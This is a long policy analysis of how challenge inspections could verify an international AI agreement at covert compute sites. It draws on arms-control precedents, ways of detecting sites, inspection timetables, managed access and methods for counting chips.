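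Under the Treaty on Open Skies, which 34 states eventually joined, members flew unarmed planes with cameras over one another's territory from 2002. Each flight carried people from both the observing and the observed state. The observing state proposed the route. The observed state could insist on supplying the plane, and if it let the observing state use its own, it sent monitors on the flight. Each side could examine the cameras beforehand. Afterward, the observing state compiled the mission report, both states had the images, and any other member could buy copies. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

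An aircraft can't look inside a warehouse, so the shared record from observation flights is more relevant to a compute site than the crew is. Two governments with identical images could dispute what an image showed, but neither could fabricate one. Inspectors at a compute site could likewise give both governments the same photographs and list of serial numbers before leaving the building. Selling copies to other members of the agreement would be harder to accept, because a floor plan that reassures an ally could also help someone plan sabotage.

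### How a host observer helps and gets in the way

Inspectors need someone who knows the building. A server hall has high-voltage equipment and may have a fire system that floods rooms with gas. A host official can tell the team what is dangerous, find the person with the keys and get the delivery records. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention instructs its escort officers to protect a facility's confidential information and to clear up doubts during an inspection. If the suspicious power supply at the warehouse turns out to feed a cold store, an honest host will want an official there to show the inspectors the compressors and invoices.

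An official escorting the inspectors can steer them, for example by taking them to the wrong building, spending an hour on the loading bay or describing a locked basement as disused. The main defense is the inspectors' right to choose what they examine. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they may also use their own location-finding equipment to check that they are at the right site, and the host must give them a map or sketch, drawn to scale, of every structure there. The team can plan to divide into subgroups, which makes it harder for one guide to control everyone. But it must show its inspection plan to the host's representatives, so they know in advance which rooms it wants to see.

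Delay is harder to police. Like the IAEA's rules, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires that escorts not delay or hinder the team, and it limits the opening briefing to three hours. But an escort who can't find a key may be obstructing the inspectors or may just have lost it, and nobody on site has the power to decide which. The inspectors can report poor cooperation, which is an effective threat against a host that expects the inspection to clear it. A host hiding, say, 10,000 chips would rather be reported for poor cooperation than have the chips reported.

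A host observer can also frighten witnesses, and the chemical weapons inspection rules are weakest on this point. Inspectors may interview any of the staff, but only with the host's representatives in the room, who can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the team insists, the team gives the host the question in writing and may note a refusal to answer in its report. These rules don't help when an employee lies because a security official is listening. In 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people without Iraqi officials present.

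This matters little for counting chips, but inspectors would probably have to ask the engineers to learn whether somebody had trained a model in the building or where forty missing racks had gone. An AI agreement that kept the chemical rule would protect the host's secrets well, but inspectors would learn little from the host's staff.

The host may also want to find out what the inspectors suspect and who told them. The Convention therefore makes the team's papers and living quarters inviolable and lets the team send coded messages to headquarters.

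### What negotiators have chosen so far

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden keep a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days using it to look for lessons for AI. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), one of the results, compared 99 compliance mechanisms (provisions for checking compliance) in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

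In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other under 95 percent of the mechanisms ("party-on-party" inspection). Institutions supplied the inspectors for 4.9 percent of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties and 47.4 percent of those in multilateral ones. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), which came out of the same event, gives the bilateral party-on-party count as 58 of 61 mechanisms. It puts the number of agreements at 31, although it too has 99 mechanisms in total.

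In the data Chennery and colleagues examined, institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which begin with a suspicion, though they account for only 21 percent of all mechanisms. Pairs of states nearly always send their own inspectors, so negotiators of a US-Chinese agreement face conflicting precedents. The two governments could perhaps inspect each other's declared data centers and have a neutral team inspect suspected sites, but no known AI proposal sets this out.

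The counts can't show which kind of team works better. They record what treaties provide for, so a clause that nobody has ever used counts as much as one used for thousands of visits. The 99 mechanisms also aren't independent of one another. If American and Soviet negotiators copied their own earlier drafts, that copying could account for much of the 95 percent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that pairs of states may also prefer mutual inspection because it is easy for two to organize. They add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. Comparing effectiveness would require knowing how many violations each kind of team had missed, which nobody knows.

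Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty and warn that it would struggle to hire. By their figures, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring should be easier for inspections of covert sites, because someone who has installed servers can recognize a rack of AI chips without being able to design a model.

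They also want unusual readings from a monitoring network to trigger some inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. Because no state would have requested such an inspection, the treaty would have to say whether any state could send an observer.

### Inspectors inside the AI companies

The closest thing to a current proposal for US-Chinese teams is Whole-Lab Inspection, which covers company laboratories. Choussat and Khoja (2026), who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, describe it in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. Inspectors from the United States and China would enter each other's leading AI companies, walk around the data centers and question employees. They would also get read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company uses its chips. This would let them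 see roughly what a company's head of information security sees.

The companies already log most of what the inspectors would need, so no new technology would be required. The inspectors could have AI systems search the logs for possible violations and then investigate the results themselves. Choussat and Khoja think such teams could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own.

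Whole-Lab Inspection resembles START in placing each party's inspectors inside the other's facilities, but it would give them much broader access, opening nearly everything to a rival. Choussat and Khoja reply that the rival can steal most of it anyway, since employees change jobs, researchers publish and hackers get in. This is a fair point about a commercial laboratory with thousands of staff, but it is less convincing for an intelligence agency's computing center, which guards its secrets much better and so has more to lose by letting inspectors in. Governments may also refuse to hand over what they know others are stealing, if only because theft is slow and incomplete.

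Whole-Lab Inspection, like any scheme that starts from a list of known places, could miss a site that a ministry runs with its own engineers. Choussat and Khoja acknowledge this gap and would address it by accounting for chips. The main chip makers would hand over their production and sales records, auditors would subtract the chips at declared projects from the total, and analysts would check satellite images and electricity use as a further precaution. Choussat and Khoja are confident in this method because so few companies make the chips.

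The subtraction has to be very accurate to reveal a site of the size discussed here. If the records show that a country has bought the equivalent of a million H100s, a 1 percent error in the sales records or the declarations is 10,000 chips, enough to hide the entire site. A real shortfall might also consist of chips that had failed or that a dealer had resold abroad. Even if auditors ruled all that out, they would not know which building held the 10,000 missing chips.

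Inspectors inside the companies might notice clues, such as a group of engineers leaving for the same unnamed employer or a large, unexplained copy of a model's code. They would have no right to follow those engineers to a warehouse, so somebody would have to use the clues to request an inspection of a particular address.

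## From first suspicion to entry: evidence, request and notice

A state must specify a particular building when it requests a challenge inspection, so it has to find one first. It can use satellite images, signs of electricity use, chip sales and information from people who know the site. The example site, with 10,000 chips, is about as small as analysts could hope to spot from above.

### Heat and electricity

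Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how small a site can be and still be found by outsiders. They conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts (MW), if nobody is hiding them. If the operator works to conceal a site, nobody can rule out one of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

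Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it can reveal a site. Removing 10 MW of heat takes tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A smaller site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

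The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier of 2025, which used software to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. But only four were below, the largest at 3.2 MW, so the study doesn't show whether the software can detect data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW. The real limit could be well below 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers. But the perfect hit rate above 10 MW doesn't show how often the software would flag a building that isn't a data center.

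Treating 10 MW as 10,000 H100-equivalents is also going out of date, because the conversion fits actual H100s, which Nvidia began selling in 2022. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that chips' computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips three years newer than the H100 would do the same work on a quarter of the power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would then draw about 2.5 MW, in the range where Clymer's software found nothing, and a 10 MW site would hold about 40,000. If an agreement sets its limit in H100-equivalents, violations will become harder to detect by satellite every year.

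Electricity use offers a separate clue. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's demand is high and nearly constant. If the host says its warehouse is a cold store, that could explain a steady load of 1 MW, but hardly 10 MW. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much around the clock, so the load alone doesn't identify an AI site. The host state may not share the power company's records, and those records wouldn't include any electricity the operator generates itself.

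Public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed very large power users, and burying such a line takes a long time and is itself visible, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It includes a full draft treaty, with an article on challenge inspections.

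Combining clues shortens the list of suspect buildings. Suppose a region has 1,000 buildings of the right size, one of which is the covert site, and 3 percent of the others have unusually large cooling plants. Satellite images would narrow the list to the covert site and about 30 others. If a tenth of those others also have a large, steady power demand, electricity records would leave three of them. The requesting state could inspect all four remaining buildings within a year, even under a small quota. This works only if the covert site shows both signs, and a host that disguises its cooling will probably try to disguise its power demand too.

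Other sensors help less at this stage. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise must be placed near the building, so they can only strengthen an existing suspicion. Intercepted network traffic reveals little, because during training the chips exchange most of their data inside the building.

### Chip records and insiders

Sales records can show that a country probably has more chips than it declares. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.1 million to China without naming owners and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this count, expect that further work would trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough to fill a hundred sites like the one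 in the example.

Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, either. Epoch has located data centers that hold only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large data centers. Smuggled chips are even harder to track, so outsiders can estimate their number only roughly. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

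Purchases of other equipment may reveal a site's location more directly than chip purchases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, and that their suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal hidden sites. Chips are small and easy to resell, but a large chiller has to be delivered to the place where it will run. If a company with no known data center orders 10 MW of cooling, the delivery address is worth checking.

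Insiders can report details that satellites can't show, such as which floor the chips are on or the week they arrived. A data center needs researchers, electricians and cooling technicians, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for checking on other states, even for clusters of about 16 chips, which no satellite would find. That rating is a judgment rather than a measurement, and small sites have fewer employees who could come forward.

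*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure and anonymous channels for people to report secret projects. It also suggests that intelligence agencies begin with the people and organizations most likely to do forbidden research, and watch for chip rentals and hiring. An agency might find a covert site by noticing where a group of engineers now goes to work.

An insider's tip may be mistaken or motivated by revenge on an employer, and a host could plant a false one to make its accuser waste an inspection and look foolish. A requesting state would want some physical sign, such as an unexplained cooling plant, before it acted on one person's word. It would also have to decide how much to reveal, since a detail known to only a few people could expose the informant.

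### Filing the request

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed procedure for getting from a suspicion to an inspection. Members should, "whenever possible", ask each other for an explanation first, though the Convention lets them skip this step. The state that receives such a question has 10 days to answer. A state can also send its question through the Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours and again allows 10 days for the reply. Asking first makes sense for a chemical plant that can't move, but at a suspected compute site the question would warn the host and give it 10 days to clear the building.

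Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It may check with the Director-General beforehand that a team is ready to leave. The Convention's Verification Annex requires the request to name the host state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule the host may have broken and the proposed observer. The request must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The Annex sets no standard of proof, and the word "appropriate" seems to leave room to protect a source. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that nothing is missing and helps the state complete it if necessary.

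The requesting state can withhold the exact location until the Director-General needs it to notify the host. It must then supply a site diagram with coordinates, if possible to the nearest second, which is about 30 meters on the ground. An insider who knows only that the chips are somewhere in an industrial park would therefore not be much help. The requesting state also proposes a perimeter that runs at least 10 meters outside any building and does not cut through existing fences.

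The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and only by a vote of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. The requesting state and the host may not take part in the decision, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspection. Arms controllers call this a "red light" procedure, because the inspection goes ahead unless enough states object. If eleven members do not vote, the inspection goes ahead even if all the others side with the host.

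The Council afterward considers whether the request was within the Convention's scope and whether the requesting state abused its right. If the state did, the Council considers whether it should bear some of the cost. The bill would matter little to a government worried about 10,000 hidden AI chips. Embarrassment in front of the other members would probably do more to deter it from abusing the right.

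This arrangement can give the host early warning, a weakness that matters especially for chips. The Council receives the request, which names the host, before the host has to receive the location. If the host or one of its allies sits on the Council, the host may learn that inspectors are coming before its official notice starts. It won't know which building they want to inspect, but a government with only one secret site can guess.

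### The timetable from notice to entry

The Director-General must give the host at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. With exactly 12 hours' notice, the latest times the Annex allows for an undeclared site are as follows.

| Hours after notice | What happens by then |
|---|---|
| 12 | The team arrives at the point of entry |
| 24 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
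| 36 | The host accepts the proposed perimeter or suggests another |
| 48 | The team reaches the perimeter and begins watching the exits itself |
| 120 | The team gets access to the area inside |

Most of the delay comes from the host's right to dispute the perimeter. If the host rejects the line drawn by the requesting state, it has 24 hours from the team's arrival in the country to propose another. The alternative must enclose the whole requested area, so the host can't use it to exclude a building from the inspection. Even without agreement, the host must bring the inspectors to its own line within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. If the two sides still disagree after another 72 hours, the host's line becomes final. Those 36 and 72 hours make up the 108 hours within which the host must provide access.

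A host thus gains time from the dispute, though no territory, and can keep the inspectors farther from the walls. While the team waits, it may point its monitoring instruments inward and take air or soil samples in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. At a compute site, inspectors in that band could see whether the cooling plant was still running.

Declared plants get far less time. The host must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of their arrival, and at most of these plants the briefing and discussion before entry may last no more than three hours, for a total of about 39 hours including the 12 hours' notice. A state can take three times as long to open a site it has kept off its list. The extra time protects legal sites that are secret, but it also means the slowest timetable applies where a violator would most likely hide something.

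### Emptying the building in 120 hours

AI chips commonly sit eight to a server, so 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. With 120 hours between notice and entry, a host would have to remove about ten servers an hour to empty the building. If a crew of three needed half an hour to disconnect a server, take it out and load it, five crews working around the clock could do the job. The crew's speed is a guess, but even if the work took three times as long, a government could find enough people to do it.

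If the host wanted to keep inspectors from seeing the trucks, it would have to finish within 48 hours, before the team reached the perimeter. It would need to move 26 servers an hour, which takes 13 crews at the same speed. Finishing within 24 hours, before anyone had to record anything, would take 26 crews, or about 80 people. A typical eight-chip server weighs around 130 kilograms, so the whole load would weigh about 160 tonnes. Eight or nine heavy trucks could carry that, and a busy warehouse may handle more trucks than that in a day.

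The record of departing vehicles is supposed to reveal such a removal. From 24 hours after notice, the host must collect information on every vehicle leaving the requested perimeter and give it to the inspectors when they arrive. The host chooses whether to use its own traffic logs, photographs or videos, or to let members of the inspection team keep the record. A host that is moving chips would therefore be responsible for reporting its own trucks. The inspectors would have no good way to tell a complete and accurate log from one with nine entries missing.

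Once the inspectors take over, they can photograph the exits and inspect departing vehicles, although the host may limit what they see inside the vehicles. They have no right to inspect people or private passenger cars leaving the site. That exemption does limited harm when inspectors are looking for a stock of chemical shells. An H100 chip costs roughly $30,000 and is small enough to carry, so negotiators of an AI agreement would have reason to drop the exemption.

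The requesting state can fill part of the gap itself by arranging satellite coverage of the building before it files the request, while the host is still unaware. But satellites don't cover one place continuously, and an image of a truck doesn't show its cargo. Putting neutral observers at the gates as soon as the host receives notice would be more reliable. This might be practical if the agreement already kept inspectors at declared data centers in the same country, since they could drive to the site while the main team was still in the air. No known proposal includes such a rule.

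A low limit on undeclared chips would also make it harder for the host to clear the site. Scher and colleagues would require states to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Under that rule, three servers left behind with eight H100s each would be a violation, so the host would have to empty the building almost completely. Someone is more likely to overlook a rack when the removal is larger and more hurried.

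Moving the servers also disrupts the operator's work, whatever the inspectors find. The operator must interrupt any training run and can't use the chips until it connects them somewhere else with enough power and cooling. If the requesting state mainly wanted to stop the training, even a late inspection of an empty hall might delay that training by some weeks.

### What would remain after the chips had gone

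A host could load the servers onto trucks much faster than it could dismantle the data center around them. A 10 MW data center needs transformers, switchgear, heavy cables and a large cooling plant, often with a substation nearby. Contractors take months to install this equipment, and a crew that tore it out in five days would leave cut pipes, concrete bases and holes in the walls. If the host left it in place, it would have to explain why a warehouse needs as much electricity as several thousand homes.

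The network cabling may be the most revealing part of an empty hall. Cryptocurrency miners also fill halls with hot, power-hungry machines, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, so a host could claim that a miner had just moved out. Dense fiber-optic cabling between the racks would make that claim less plausible, because the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly, while mining machines work almost independently.

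Delivery and electricity records cover the months before anyone gave notice, and the host doesn't control every copy. The host could pressure its own power company to alter meter readings, but it would find it harder to make a foreign chiller maker or a shipping company alter its files, which might show what arrived and when. Inspectors could compare those files with the equipment still in the building.

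Shutting the site down would also leave a trace. Electricity demand would fall by 10 MW and the cooling plant would go cold. Baker and colleagues list infrared imaging as one way to find hidden data centers. A series of infrared images might show that a building that had been hot for months began to cool a few hours after the host received notice. A fault or planned maintenance could have the same effect, but the timing would be hard to explain as coincidence.

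Together, these traces could show that the building had recently housed a data center of roughly a certain size, but not how many AI chips it had held or where those chips were now. Chemicals and nuclear material are harder to remove without trace, because they soak into concrete or leave particles that inspectors can collect on a wipe. That is partly why the chemical timetable could be slow. Chips themselves leave no residue, so an AI agreement that copied the 120 hours would adopt a delay suited to a different kind of evidence.

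### Faster and slower nuclear procedures

The Additional Protocol, the agreement that widened the IAEA's access to nuclear sites, normally requires only 24 hours' notice. Two hours can be enough if inspectors are already at a site and want to see another building there. The agency makes the request itself, so no state has to accuse another and no council has to vote. However, at a place with no declared nuclear connection, inspectors are mainly limited to taking environmental samples. If the state can't provide access, it must try to satisfy the agency at a neighboring location or in some other way. Environmental samples taken nearby may reveal uranium but will not reveal servers.

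Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's "green light" procedure, an inspection needs approval before it can start. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to vote in favor within 96 hours of the request. The suspected state would learn of the request within six hours, and the inspectors would arrive in the country within six days. An underground explosion leaves a cavity and radioactive gases that may seep out for weeks, so the delay does limited damage. The same delay would be much more harmful at a warehouse full of chips. Requiring 30 votes also makes it easier for the suspected state's allies to block an inspection, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

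The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program had the slowest timetable. If the IAEA asked to enter an undeclared site and Iran objected, the two had 14 days to find a solution. If they failed, a commission of Iran, six other states and the European Union had seven days to decide what Iran should do, with five of the eight votes needed. Iran then had three days to carry out the decision. The 24-day total drew heavy criticism in the United States, and the deal's supporters replied that traces of uranium would last longer. That reply would not work for AI chips, because at two servers an hour, a couple of crews could empty the example site well before the inspectors came in.

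The commission's voting rule served a requesting state better than its timetable did. Iran could not block a decision alone, and the United States and the European members could outvote Iran, China and Russia together. A requesting state cares about both speed and protection from a veto, and a procedure may do well on one and badly on the other.

### Article X of the draft superintelligence treaty

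Koopmanschap and Barten found challenge inspections in six of the eight AI proposals they compared. One of the six, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would let parties request them at facilities suspected of exceeding compute thresholds, on the model of the chemical weapons inspectorate. Scher and colleagues set out the procedure in more detail in Article X of their draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training.

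An inspection under Article X requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The article does not set a test for credibility, but it describes where the information should come from. Each state uses its own intelligence services and promises not to interfere with other states' national technical means or deliberately conceal things from them. A division of the coalition's technical body collects what states choose to share. The other main source is whistleblowers, who may be employees, officials or suppliers. States would have to protect them and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum, and any contract forbidding them to report would have no force. Either a satellite image or an engineer's account could therefore be enough if the coalition's Executive Council found it convincing.

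Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. During that time others may watch the site, and officials from a member state may inspect people and vehicles as they leave. These exit checks are stricter than those under the chemical rules, which exempt people and private cars. But the draft does not exclude the host's own officials from doing the checks, so they could have the same weakness as the host's traffic log. It also doesn't explain how foreign officials would reach the gate in time. Scher and colleagues want inspectors at declared data centers, and some of these inspectors might be close enough to help.

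The short deadline suits the draft's low limit on training, which would ban any run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 1.2 days. At the slower rate assumed in the earlier estimate of 29 days for 10^25, the chips would need about three days. Either way, under the chemical timetable the operator could start a banned run when the notice arrived and finish it before the inspectors entered.

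The table compares how quickly a host would have to work under each procedure to clear the 1,250 servers before inspectors arrived.

| Procedure | Who can approve or stop the inspection | Warning the host gets | Servers it must remove per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Three-quarters of the Council can stop it | Up to 120 hours before entry, with minimum notice | 10 |
| Additional Protocol | The IAEA decides to ask | Usually 24 hours | 52 |
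| Test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 Council members must approve it | Nearly six days before the team reaches the country | 9 |
| 2015 Iran agreement | Five of eight commission members can require access | Up to 24 days | 2 |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Every Council member must approve it | 24 hours after approval | 52 |

The last row makes the draft look faster than it is, because the 24 hours begin only after the Council has decided. At the start the Council would have only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any action. If the United States wanted to inspect a building in China, China would learn of the suspicion as soon as the Council took up the request, and could move equipment out before giving its answer. The draft's dispute procedure offers a gentler route, but it gives the suspected state five days to explain itself, which is already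 as long as the chemical timetable from notice to entry.

Beijing could also vote no. The chemical weapons rules prevent this by barring the accuser and the accused from voting, but on a council of two that would leave nobody to decide. Another version of the article, *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, appears on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. It requires only a majority of the Council and sends officials of a new international agency. Majority voting would be an improvement on a larger council, but on a council of two both members would still have to agree.

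Both versions also require the host and the requesting state to approve the inspectors. The inspecting body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, which would prevent a long argument on the day if the lists were complete. Host officials and requesting-state observers do not appear in the article, so negotiators would have to add them to make this a joint inspection.

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any one party's territory, more than either figure in the 1963 test-ban talks. This limit also suggests a way around the veto. Under their nuclear treaties, the United States and Russia each had a yearly quota of inspections that it could use without the other's permission. If the two leading AI powers had the same right, the limit of 20 would protect the host from harassment, and the Council would not need to vote on each request. Scher and colleagues do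 not propose this, and a government with many secret buildings might well find 20 unannounced visits harder to accept than 20 it could refuse.

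## What inspectors may see and measure inside

What inspectors need to see depends on what the agreement forbids. The host may have to show that the building holds no AI chips, that it holds fewer than an agreed number, or that nobody is using the chips there for prohibited work. Each claim is harder to check than the one before it, and checking it exposes more of the host's secrets. The presence of 10,000 chips at an undeclared site would already be a violation, but other governments would still want to know how the chips were used before deciding how to respond. A host that admitted hiding them might insist that they were used only for weather forecasting, and those governments would want to know whether that was true.

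| What the host claims | Evidence that would be enough | What else the inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| The building holds no AI chips | A look into every space big enough for a server cabinet | The layout of the building and roughly what each room is for |
| It holds fewer than an agreed number | A count of the chips by model, and proof that the count left out no room | How much computing power the host has there |
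| The chips do no prohibited work | Records or measurements that account for nearly all of the chips' working time | Possibly the host's models, data and code |

This breakdown is an inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly separates the search for undeclared chips from checks on how owners use declared chips.

Inspectors can prove a violation much faster than they can confirm compliance. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a team could stop after finding three servers full of H100s. To confirm that a building held no more than 16, the team would have to account for every cabinet, storeroom and crate.

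The agreement would also have to define "AI chip". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* borrows the criteria in US export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centers. Those criteria exclude most ordinary processors and most graphics chips for home computers, so a hall of conventional servers would pass inspection.

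### Managed access, from a chemical plant to a server hall

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host the right to protect anything on the site unrelated to chemical weapons, and Part X of its Verification Annex lists measures the host may take. Negotiators wrote the list with factories and laboratories in mind, and some of the measures suit a compute site much better than others.

The host may remove sensitive papers from offices. Removing contracts or personnel files would do little harm at a compute site, since inspectors don't need them to count servers. But delivery notes, electricity bills and maintenance logs are some of the best evidence of what was in the building last month, so an AI agreement could list the records that the host must leave in place.

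The host may also cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers. This matters more at a compute site than at a chemical plant, because the computers are what the inspectors came to see. Covering a screen or a project name on a label would be reasonable, but covering a whole row of cabinets would defeat the inspection unless the team could test what was underneath. A meter on the power cable could distinguish a running cabinet of AI servers from an ordinary one even under a cover, because the AI cabinet draws perhaps 30 to 40 kilowatts when full, while an ordinary one often draws less than 10.

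The list also includes logging off computers and turning off devices that display data. In a chemical plant, this protects formulas and production figures but leaves in place the tanks, pipes and residues that inspectors want to examine. At a compute site, inspectors can still check whether AI chips are present and count them, but they lose most of the evidence of what the chips were doing, such as the list of running programs, the logs of earlier ones and the readings of power use. If the operator also cuts the power, any model in the chips' working memory is lost. An agreement that restricted how chips are used would therefore have to forbid the host from logging off or shutting down the machines after receiving notice of an inspection. Hosts would resist, because the same screens show the secrets they most want to protect.

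Under random selective access, inspectors may enter only a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms inside a sensitive building, but they choose which ones. This works when a violation is spread over many rooms. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and the inspectors may pick eight. If ten rooms hold AI chips, the inspectors have a 92 percent chance of picking at least one, but if all the chips are in one room, the chance is 20 percent. Roughly 300 cabinets can hold 10,000 chips and fit into a single hall of under 1,000 square meters, so choosing rooms at random greatly favors the host.

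Random selection is more useful inside the hall. If the host says that its 300 cabinets hold only ordinary servers, but a quarter of them hold AI chips, inspectors who open 20 at random have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one cabinet with AI chips.

In exceptional cases the host may admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site. One trained person can count cabinets, and the host has fewer visitors to watch. But a lone inspector can't watch the back door while counting at the front, so the host could move servers into rooms the inspector had already left. Sealing each room after the count would prevent this, though nobody else on the team could confirm the figures. Admitting a single inspector may be more useful for examining code, because the host would want as few people as possible to see it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors with access to code could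 live on site and have limited communication with their home country.

### When the host closes a door

Part X also requires the host to allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. The host may not use those rules or national security to conceal a violation. If it covers something or keeps inspectors away from it, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show in another way that it is unrelated to the suspected violation. The methods the Chemical Weapons Convention mentions include lifting part of a cover and letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

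A host might refuse entry to a 200-square-meter room, saying that an intelligence agency keeps its servers there. The room could hold about 2,000 AI chips. A look from the doorway would show cabinets but not their contents, so the host might let the inspectors measure the power going into the room instead. At about one kilowatt per H100, a reading of 60 kilowatts would mean no more than about 60 H100s could be running inside.

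That reading would rule out a large training cluster running in the room, but not a breach of a 16-chip limit. With chips three years newer, the ceiling would be about 240 H100-equivalents. The meter also can't detect chips that are switched off. To rule those out, the inspectors would have to look inside some of the cabinets, perhaps one in ten, with the screens and labels covered.

However, the host only has to make an effort, which may fail. Part X lets the host decide whether to lift a cover. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general rules, inspectors who still can't tell what an object or building is for may ask for a photograph of it, and they must include the unresolved question in their report. Negotiators of an AI agreement could strengthen the host's duty by agreeing in advance on what it must offer in place of entry. For a closed room, this could be a power reading and a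 look inside a few cabinets chosen by the inspectors.

### Walls, power and cooling

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to begin, where possible, with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable. It also limits a challenge inspection to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. At a compute site, both rules favor inspecting the building first, then the chips and cables, and the contents of the computers last.

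Inspectors can check the host's scale drawing against the building with a tape measure or a laser rangefinder. Suppose the building measures 60 by 35 meters on the outside, or 2,100 square meters, and the rooms inside add up to 1,750. If walls, shafts and stairwells take up another 100, 250 square meters are unaccounted for, enough for about 80 cabinets and 2,500 chips. The inspectors would ask to see what is behind the walls. Floor measurements won't reveal a basement, so the inspectors would also follow the stairs, pipes and cable ducts downward.

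The IAEA makes similar checks at nuclear plants, sometimes during construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms or piping. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at AI data centers, but only as a supplement to stronger methods. At a covert site, no outsider would have watched the construction, so inspectors could check only the finished building.

Power and cooling limit how many chips a building can run. Inspectors can read the ratings on transformers, chillers and backup generators, then watch the host's electrician attach a meter to measure the actual load. If 10 MW flows into the building and the compressors, lights and elevators account for 1.5 MW, the inspectors need to find out where the other 8.5 MW goes. The heat also has to leave the building, so the cooling plant gives a second estimate of the power used. Baker and colleagues recommend cross-checks of this kind and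 warn that a site may have hidden power cables or unmetered generators.

All this takes only ordinary instruments. The transformer ratings are useful even if the operator shut everything down when the notice arrived, because they stay the same when nothing is running. But a large electrical supply shows only that the building could run many chips. If the host converted an old factory, the supply may have been there already.

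### Counting the chips

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated it highly feasible to count chips and check their identifiers, with less than a year of preparation. They expected the difficulty to be getting governments to admit inspectors.

A complete count would still be slow, because the chips sit inside servers. If a technician needs 20 minutes to switch off, open and close a server, 1,250 servers take about 417 hours of work. Four crews working around the clock would need 104 hours, more than the 84 the chemical rules allow. A random sample is much quicker. Suppose the host says that each server holds four chips, but a tenth of the servers hold eight. If inspectors open 44 servers at random, they have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one with eight chips, and a single crew can do this in about 15 hours.

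Serial numbers help inspectors avoid counting the same chip twice if somebody moves it between rooms. The inspectorate could also compare the numbers with sales records and the inventories of declared data centers to learn where the chips came from. A host that had bought chips from smugglers would be reluctant to reveal the serial numbers, because they could lead investigators to its suppliers.

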